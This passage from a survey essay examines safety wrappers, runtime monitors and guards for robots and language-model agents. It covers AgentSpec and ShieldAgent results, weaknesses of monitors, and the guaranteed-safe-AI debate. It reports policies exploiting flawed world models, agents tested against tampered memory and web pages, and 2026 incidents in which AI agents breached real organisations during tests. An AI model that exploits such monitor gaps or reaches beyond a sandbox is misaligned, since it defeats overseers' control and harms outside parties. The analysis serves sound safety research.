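Reducing this to 1% would require a rate of about 0.00000028 per frame. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 11 million independent frames without a violation, or about 300 hours of driving.

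A safety proof by induction needs its assumption to hold at every step. One bad estimate can take the vehicle out of the safe set, and the proof then no longer applies, even if every later estimate is accurate. The chance of leaving the conditions the proof covers therefore accumulates over time. The risk from permitted actions in probabilistic shields also accumulates, but the model used there includes that risk.

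The 97% figure is the probability that the proof's assumption fails at some point. The probability of a crash may be much lower, because a violation does not always cause an accident, as the simulated landings with nonconforming estimates showed.

Consecutive frames are also seldom independent. Suppose violations come in runs of 100 frames, perhaps because of glare, with the same average rate of 0.0001. The probability of at least one run in an hour is about 3.5%, but each run lasts 10 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 200 m at 20 m/s. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of a violation in a given hour and understates the danger when one occurs.

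### Policies that exploit a wrong model

A wrapper's theorem holds for every policy, but only if the model is correct. When the model is wrong, safety depends on the policy's behaviour again. A cautious policy that brakes 60 m from the obstacle will stop safely on the wet road, whatever the wrapper assumes about the brakes. A policy rewarded for speed may learn to accelerate until the wrapper intervenes, and then stopping safely depends on the brakes delivering 8 m/s² on every approach.

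Reinforcement learning can make this worse when a policy trains inside a learned model of the world. A policy that finds an error in the model can earn a high predicted reward for behaviour that fails in reality. Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reaches its goal in a simulated maze by passing through walls.

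*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if they rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that this holds for almost any imperfect model when the set of policies is large enough, for example when a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions. In the proof, the two policies differ by a small change that raises the expected reward in one model and lowers it in the other. The only exceptions to the result are models that rank all policies identically and models in which every policy earns the same reward. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not prevent exploitability.

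The theorem concerns rewards, not safety, and the difference between the two policies may be tiny. It also does not show that training will find such a pair. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on a task where a two-link pendulum must swing upright. The differences were small over ten test episodes for each of three training runs, which suggests that the policy was not exploiting its model. The likely reasons are a short planning horizon and replanning at every step.

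Another option is to repair the model. In *RENEW*, models trained on 500 maze transitions predicted between 84% and 88% of transitions correctly, depending on the size of the maze. To repair the models, Bhamidipaty and colleagues used 1,600 judgements of which of two predicted sequences was more realistic, concentrating on states where the model was uncertain. Accuracy rose to between 94% and 97%. *RENEW* measured the model's errors and *Dream-MPC* compared rewards, but neither put an optimising policy behind a wrapper with a faulty model, so neither shows how often a policy would find the wrapper's mistakes.

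### Monitoring the assumptions

If an assumption may fail, a designer can check it while the machine operates. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) adds a second requirement to the contract, that a monitor raise an alarm if the assumption fails.

The monitor can check only the information it receives. Sokolsky and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds up the distances between satellite positions. Each line of input should contain a time, a latitude and a longitude. One version reads a number at a time, and another reads a line at a time. Suppose a new sensor adds altitude to each line. The first version reads the altitude as the next time, which soon produces impossible values and an alarm. The second version ignores the altitude and works correctly. But if the line breaks disappear, the second version reads only the first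 position and returns a wrong distance without an alarm.

The vehicle's braking assumption is hard to monitor. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² works equally well on both roads, so the difference appears only when the vehicle brakes hard. If it first brakes hard at 25.8 m, the alarm comes too late, because stopping from 20 m/s on the wet road takes 50 m. A rain sensor could give an earlier warning, but relying on it assumes that rain is the only cause of poor grip, so the monitor would miss ice or spilled oil.

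In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine the estimates, for example by multiplying them. They tested this on two simulated systems with neural controllers: a car that had to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, with a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin.

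The assumptions mattered for safety. When one failed, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%. Multiplying the two estimates predicted these failures better than either estimate alone, with an AUC of 0.78 for the car and 0.82 for the underwater vehicle. AUC is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen safe case above a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

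The combined estimate was less reliable as a probability. In its worst range, it overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points on both systems. Tuning it to be more cautious corrected the overestimate for the underwater vehicle but hardly helped for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than a final judgement.

Ruchkin and colleagues' theory also requires that the model account for most safe behaviour and that the probability estimates be accurate. The estimates are calibrated on earlier runs, so they may not be accurate for a new kind of fault. Ruchkin and colleagues list monitoring the assumptions of other monitors as a longer-term goal, but the monitors added to do this would also need assumptions.

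### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another type of monitor raises an alarm when an input differs from the training data, rather than checking a stated assumption. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) does this partly with two neural networks. The first stays fixed, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's outputs on familiar inputs. Their outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar inputs because the second network wasn't trained on those.

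Detection rates vary widely with the type of change. *VLA-Scope* (2026) tested a detector of unfamiliar inputs for robot policies that follow written instructions using camera images. The detector had an overall AUC of 0.945, and it caught every change to the camera but only 61% of changes to the layout of the scene. It had trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which a designer may not have. A simpler method that used only familiar examples reached an AUC of 0.818.

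An unfamiliar input also does not always cause a failure. The robot failed in 77.5% of runs with a changed camera but only 27.5% of those with a changed layout. *VLA-Scope* therefore includes a second detector that predicts failure from the run so far:

| Actions carried out | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 36% |
| 30 | 58% | 14% |
| 60 | 71% | 13% |

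Waiting makes the prediction more accurate but leaves less time to respond. The benefit of an alarm also depends on how common failures are. In this test, 46% of runs failed. If only 1% failed and the detection rates after 60 actions stayed the same, about 95% of alarms would be false. Operators might then switch the detector off, as fighter pilots might after an unnecessary recovery.

A detector can look much better than it is because of how it is tested. *The Gate, Not the Cache* (2026) studied a robot policy whose success rate fell from 100% to 66% or 50% when it reused earlier computations to save time. Two detectors checked for inconsistent plans and for differences between commanded and actual movements. In the first third of a run, when intervention was still possible, their AUC was only 0.45 to 0.65. Over the whole run, one detector's AUC appeared to reach 0.80, but this was because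 failed runs lasted longer. Correcting for length lowered it to between 0.26 and 0.44. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a less strict test would have made one detector's improvement look ten times larger.

Every detector also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets it so that 95% of familiar runs score below it, using 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real robot. With 10 runs, the threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores. The method assumes that these runs represent normal operation. If the lighting changes, harmless runs could exceed the threshold. Because the threshold is set using only familiar runs, it also does not limit how many dangerous runs score below it.

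Even a perfect detector helps only if the machine can still reach a safe state after the detector finds that an assumption is false. A designer has to prove this separately, using assumptions that still hold in the unfamiliar situation. For example, braking to a stop is a poor fallback when the detector has found that the brakes are weak.

### Widening the margins

Designers can avoid relying on an alarm by assuming worse conditions from the start. If the vehicle's contract assumed braking of only 4 m/s², the module would have to intervene at about 53.5 m instead of 27.8 m. The vehicle would be safe on the wet road but would keep almost twice the necessary distance on a dry one. Allowing for a sensor error of 3 m instead of 2 m adds only one metre. A fixed margin is therefore practical for some assumptions but adds a lot of distance for others, and it could still be too small on a patch of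 ice.

Learned safety filters need margins for errors in their world models, which predict the results of the robot's actions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that such filters can confidently classify an unfamiliar, dangerous situation as safe. Their filter treats situations where the world model is highly uncertain as hazards and steers the robot away before it reaches them. They set the uncertainty threshold with conformal prediction, which chooses a limit from errors on calibration data, and tested the filter on a robot arm in simulation and on hardware. The filter cannot avoid a hazard if the world model is wrong but has low uncertainty.

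The margin can also change during operation. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the filter compares each prediction with the state it infers from the next observation. It uses the errors to maintain a set of plausible states and evaluates each action against the least safe state in the set. Larger errors enlarge the set, so the filter becomes more conservative when predictions are poor and less so when they are accurate.

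An adaptive margin assumes that recent errors indicate how large the next one could be. That is reasonable for slow changes, such as tyre wear. But when a vehicle drives from a dry road onto ice, its recent errors all come from the dry road, so the margin will be too small for the errors that ice can cause.

### Guarantees that weaken gradually

An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is violated, even slightly. A designer can instead calculate how much harm a violation of a given size can cause. The braking formula is enough to do this for the vehicle.

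Suppose the contract assumes a deceleration of b, but the brakes deliver only b′. If braking starts at speed V with exactly the expected stopping distance left, the impact speed is

v = V√(1 − b′/b).

If the brakes are as good as assumed but the sensor error exceeds its limit by x metres, the impact speed is at most

v = √(2bx),

which is 4√x for b = 8 m/s². The table applies these formulas to a vehicle that starts braking at 20.3 m/s:

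| Braking delivered | Impact speed | Sensor error beyond the limit | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 m/s² | 5.1 m/s | 0.25 m | 2 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 10.2 m/s | 1 m | 4 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 14.4 m/s | 4 m | 8 m/s |

Impact speed rises steeply even for small violations, but impact energy, which depends on v², grows only in proportion to the violation. A designer could therefore guarantee no collision at 8 m/s² and an impact speed of at most 5.1 m/s at 7.5 m/s². Both formulas still assume that the rest of the contract holds.

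Such guarantees are uncommon. In the survey by Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 11% of the guarantee tags concerned robustness to bounded errors and disturbances, and 4% concerned resilience, which includes recovery from faults and gradual degradation. They recommend that researchers report how their results change as assumptions about sensing and perception become stricter or looser.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a gradual guarantee for planning. Suppose the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to any set of next states and the true probability, over all states and actions. Let ε be the largest reversal in the ranking of two policies that the designer will tolerate, meaning that the model and reality never prefer different policies by more than ε each. This is guaranteed if the planner's effective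 horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to it, is at most

H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1, the safe horizon is about 4 steps for δ = 0.1, 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001. Planning with a worse model is still useful, but the plans must be shorter.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any longer horizon is unsafe for some pair of models with the same δ. But the result covers only finite models, and the designer has to know an upper bound on δ. Because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, the bound has to hold even in situations the machine has never encountered. Confidence intervals can supply such a bound where there is enough data, but only if the environment still behaves as it did when the designer collected the data.

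## Wrappers for software agents and general-purpose AI

Most of the wrappers described so far protect vehicles, aircraft and robots, whose commands are a few numbers and whose movements follow known physics. A software agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions such as running code, opening web pages or sending emails. To wrap one the same way, a designer needs a complete list of its consequential actions, a formal specification, an environment model and a safe fallback. If an agent pays a company's invoices and answers its emails, the designer can get all four for the payments but hardly any for the emails.

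### What payments have and emails lack

The list of actions is complete if the agent can affect the world only through typed tool calls. These are requests with a fixed name and fixed fields, such as a transfer with a recipient and an amount. Software between the agent and the bank can then check every payment. An operating system controls access to files in the same way. A program can open a file only through a request to the system, which blocks the request if the program lacks permission.

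A list of actions helps much less when a single action can do almost anything. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) names 17 actions for a household robot, from picking up an object to pouring a liquid, but only one, running a Python program, for an agent that writes code. That action can delete files, contact websites or start other programs. Sending an email is also a single action, and its effect depends on the text.

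Even a simple specification, such as a spending limit, has to be written carefully. A cap of $100 per transfer still allows 50 transfers of $100, or $5,000 in total. To limit overall spending, the wrapper has to keep a running total, much as the automaton of a classical shield records how recently a valve moved.

No similar formula exists for "never send harmful advice". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. A designer could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably extract its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden phrases, may work until an agent optimises against it. An agent can also persuade someone to do something harmful without using any of those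 phrases.

The environment model for a payment is simple because the balance falls by the amount of the transfer. Effects that pass through other people are much harder to model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses misinformation as an example. The recipient of a chatbot's answer might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the designer does not know whose minds to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead people when shown out of context.

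Even a model of computers and networks can be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that month, and published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. A test can let an agent attack simulated targets freely only because the environment model contains no path to real ones. The developers believed that their tests were isolated in this way, but the model was wrong, as it was about the wet road in the braking example.

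The last requirement is a safe fallback. Refusing a payment usually does little harm, because the invoice can wait until a person reviews it. This gives a software agent an advantage over an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the data unusable, so the designer also needs a way to restore the old version. Some effects cannot be reversed like this, such as those of an email that has already misled its reader.

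### Writing and enforcing a rule

Wang and colleagues developed AgentSpec, a small language for rules that software enforces while an agent runs. One of their rules covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here an attempted transfer. The check lists the conditions under which the rule applies, and the exclamation mark means "not". If all the conditions are true, the software carries out the enforcement, here asking the user for approval. A transfer to a family member goes through without the user's approval.

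Each condition is a short Python function that returns true or false. It can use the user's original instruction and the record of the run so far, so a designer could write one that adds up earlier transfers. To apply the rules, AgentSpec intercepts the loop in which an agent plans an action, carries it out and observes the result. It can intervene before an action, after a result or when the agent declares the task finished. It can stop the agent, run an action the designer chose in advance, or ask a language model to reconsider the plan.

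In one test, a user tells a household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The agent plans to find the mug, fill it, pick it up, find the laptop and pour. The first four actions break no rule. Before the fifth, the software checks whether the laptop is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. It is not, so the software stops the agent. This one rule covers 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks in the test set. It would also block pouring water onto an object that is safe to wet if the designer had forgotten to list it.

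Without rules, the robot's agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules, it completed none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. In a second experiment, a self-driving system that had previously broken the law in eight scenarios obeyed it in all of them.

In the tests on code, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 types of risk, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. They flagged none of the 58 programs for two types of risk, but Wang and colleagues found that the agent had not written the requested flaw in those programs. For the other types, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. When the researchers examined the flagged programs, they judged 58 of the 333 harmless and let them run.

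All these rules came from the descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the experiments show that designers can express known risks as rules, but not that the rules would catch a risk nobody had described. The code rules also check a program's text before it runs, so a rule that searches for unapproved web addresses can miss one that the program puts together only while running. File permissions don't have this weakness, because the operating system applies them when the program tries to open the file.

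Enforcement adds little delay. Evaluating the conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose average run lasted 25 seconds. Writing the rules takes most of the effort, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them, using at most a tenth of the risky cases as examples. On the remaining cases, its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. They missed some sensitive files that did not appear in the examples.

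Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the household robot. Precision is the share of blocked tasks that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous tasks that the rules blocked. But they also describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases caught, which would make it the recall, so it is unclear how many dangerous tasks got through. Some rules were too broad, including one that banned pouring altogether.

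In the driving test, o1's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. One rule was supposed to limit the car's speed in fog or rain but applied only in the fast lane. The software enforced this rule as written, and the car still broke the law in other lanes.

### Guards that are language models

Once o1 has written a rule, the rule is ordinary code. It returns the same result for the same inputs, and engineers can read it, correct it and prove things about it. For example, they can prove that no payment above the limit passes, provided every payment goes through the check. They cannot prove anything comparable about a guard that uses a language model to judge whether an action is safe, because that guard is another learned component. The same applies to AgentSpec's option of prompting a model to reconsider.

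*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) combines logic with learned models. Beforehand, GPT-4o reads policy documents, such as a company's handbook, and turns them into rules in temporal logic. It then splits vague rules into more precise ones and merges duplicates, and people may review the result. When the agent proposes an action, the guard retrieves the relevant rules and uses search tools and other models to decide whether each condition is true, such as whether a page contains private data. A program then formally checks which rules the action would break.

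That check is exact, but its inputs come from models that can misread a page. A broken rule also does not always block the action. Chen and colleagues give each rule a learned weight, because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate and enforcing every one strictly would cause many false alarms. The guard gives each option, taking the action or not taking it, a probability proportional to

exp(sum of the weights of the rules that the option satisfies),

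and allows the action if its probability exceeds that of not taking it by at least a chosen margin.

Suppose buying a product would break a rule with weight 1, and not buying it would break a rule with weight 1.5. The probability of buying is then e¹·⁵/(e¹·⁵ + e¹), or about 0.62, compared with 0.38 for not buying. With a margin of 0, the guard allows the purchase even though it breaks a rule, whereas a classical shield would have blocked it.

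Chen and colleagues tested the guard on recorded runs of a web agent, some of which they had made unsafe by tampering with the agent's memory or with web pages. The guard correctly classified 90.4% of runs in the memory test and 91.7% in the web page test, compared with 73.3% and 75.8% for GPT-4o with the complete policy in its prompt. The guard wrongly flagged about 5% of safe runs and took more than 30 seconds per run.

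They also let the guard check a live agent step by step and give it feedback. The table shows the percentage of successfully completed tasks in which the agent complied with the policy:

| Website | No guard | GPT-4o with the policy | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8 | 50.2 | 65.3 |
| Content management | 53.2 | 56.1 | 68.4 |
| Reddit | 45.9 | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| GitLab | 22.8 | 26.5 | 50.7 |
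| Maps | 67.9 | 70.2 | 80.5 |
| Customer records | 36.0 | 38.5 | 55.9 |

The improvement is large, but on GitLab the agent still broke the policy in almost half of the tasks it completed. The percentages leave out failed tasks, so they don't measure how often the guard kept the agent from finishing.

A guard's accuracy on a test set also doesn't reliably predict its performance against an attacker who searches for inputs it misclassifies. But a language model can classify an email by its meaning, which a fixed rule cannot do. For the agent that handles invoices and emails, it would make sense to use fixed rules for the payments and a model for the emails, and to claim a guarantee only for the payments.

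### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a model of the environment (the "world model"), a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. It may check the AI's individual outputs instead of the AI itself, in which case the proposal describes a wrapper.

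Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Weak option | Intermediate option | Strong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | a causal model that human experts have fully audited | a model proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification | a text that an opaque AI interprets | hand-written rules for a few limited properties | a complete description of what people want in every context |
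| Verifier | improvised tests | an automated search for inputs that cause failures | a proven bound on the probability of failure |

AgentSpec's rules probably count as an intermediate specification. AgentSpec provides no world model or proof about outcomes, so an agent that follows the rules is not guaranteed safe in this sense.

The examples in the proposal vary widely in difficulty. One is an AI that translates programs between programming languages. Its specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to avoid certain security flaws. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another, an AI that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment, needs a model of the human body.

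### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that the computer's transistors would work. According to the essay, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it in place.

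The essay also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. It suggests that proving an arbitrary DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body of 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a human body would also require detailed data about its starting state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

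A comment published with the essay replies that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something narrower. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The proof requires a specification of those pathogens but no simulation of a human body. The reply is convincing for the synthesiser, although the guarantee would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the specification.

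Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The calculation accounts for the errors of a poor model, but the resulting guarantee is too weak to be useful.

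They also suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, much as a classical shield treats the wind as an opponent. This works if the set is small enough, as when a car allows for every speed at which a pedestrian might walk. But if the readers of an email might do anything with it, the verifier would have to reject almost every email.

Another answer is that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and if it can, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. However, an AI might predict well enough to reach its own goal without predicting every harmful side effect. Its model might also exist only in its weights, where no verifier could use it.

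Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis argues that a world model and a specification only shift the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly which threats matter and why they would or would not occur. He also objects that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify, but this objection does not apply to a verifier that checks only outputs.

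Dalrymple led a programme called Safeguarded AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2025) reported in November that it had abandoned selecting a team for one of the programme's main parts. It also widened the work on tools from controlling physical machines to areas such as software and hardware verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the tools should let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified results. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change of direction to rapid progress in AI and not to the critics' objections. But software is also a field where designers can often write the specification and environment model that the critics consider out of reach elsewhere.

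### Foundation models inside a Simplex design

A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that developers can use for many tasks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots that contain such models. They do not expect anyone to verify a general-purpose model soon, so they put it in the advanced controller of a Simplex design, where it controls the machine only while a monitor's safety conditions hold.

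The monitor cannot work directly with the internal numbers of a foundation model. Zheng and colleagues therefore want the system to convert what it perceives into an explicit description of objects, positions and relations, with their uncertainty. A rule such as "keep 10 m from pedestrians" can then refer to the pedestrians in this description. If the perception model leaves a pedestrian out, the car can still hit that person even when every later proof is correct. Zheng and colleagues list this gap as one of four open problems, along with turning informal requirements into specifications, combining different kinds of evidence, and keeping a certification valid as models and surroundings change.

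They also want foundation models to help build the wrapper by proposing specifications, monitors and safety limits. Independent software should check each proposal before anyone relies on it, and return any errors to the model for correction. Delgrange suggests a similar loop for a delivery robot that finds a corridor blocked. A language model would revise the specification and write a new model of the warehouse, and a verifier would check the two for contradictions.

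Such checks work well when the correct answer has a formal definition, as when a tool confirms that two programs behave identically. But comparing a drafted specification with a drafted model does not show whether either one matches the warehouse. A speed limit that applies only in the fast lane could pass a consistency check. Zheng and colleagues therefore also call for human review and tests of the complete machine. They suggest starting with tasks that have a clear test of correctness and treating verification of unrestricted general-purpose models as a long-term challenge.
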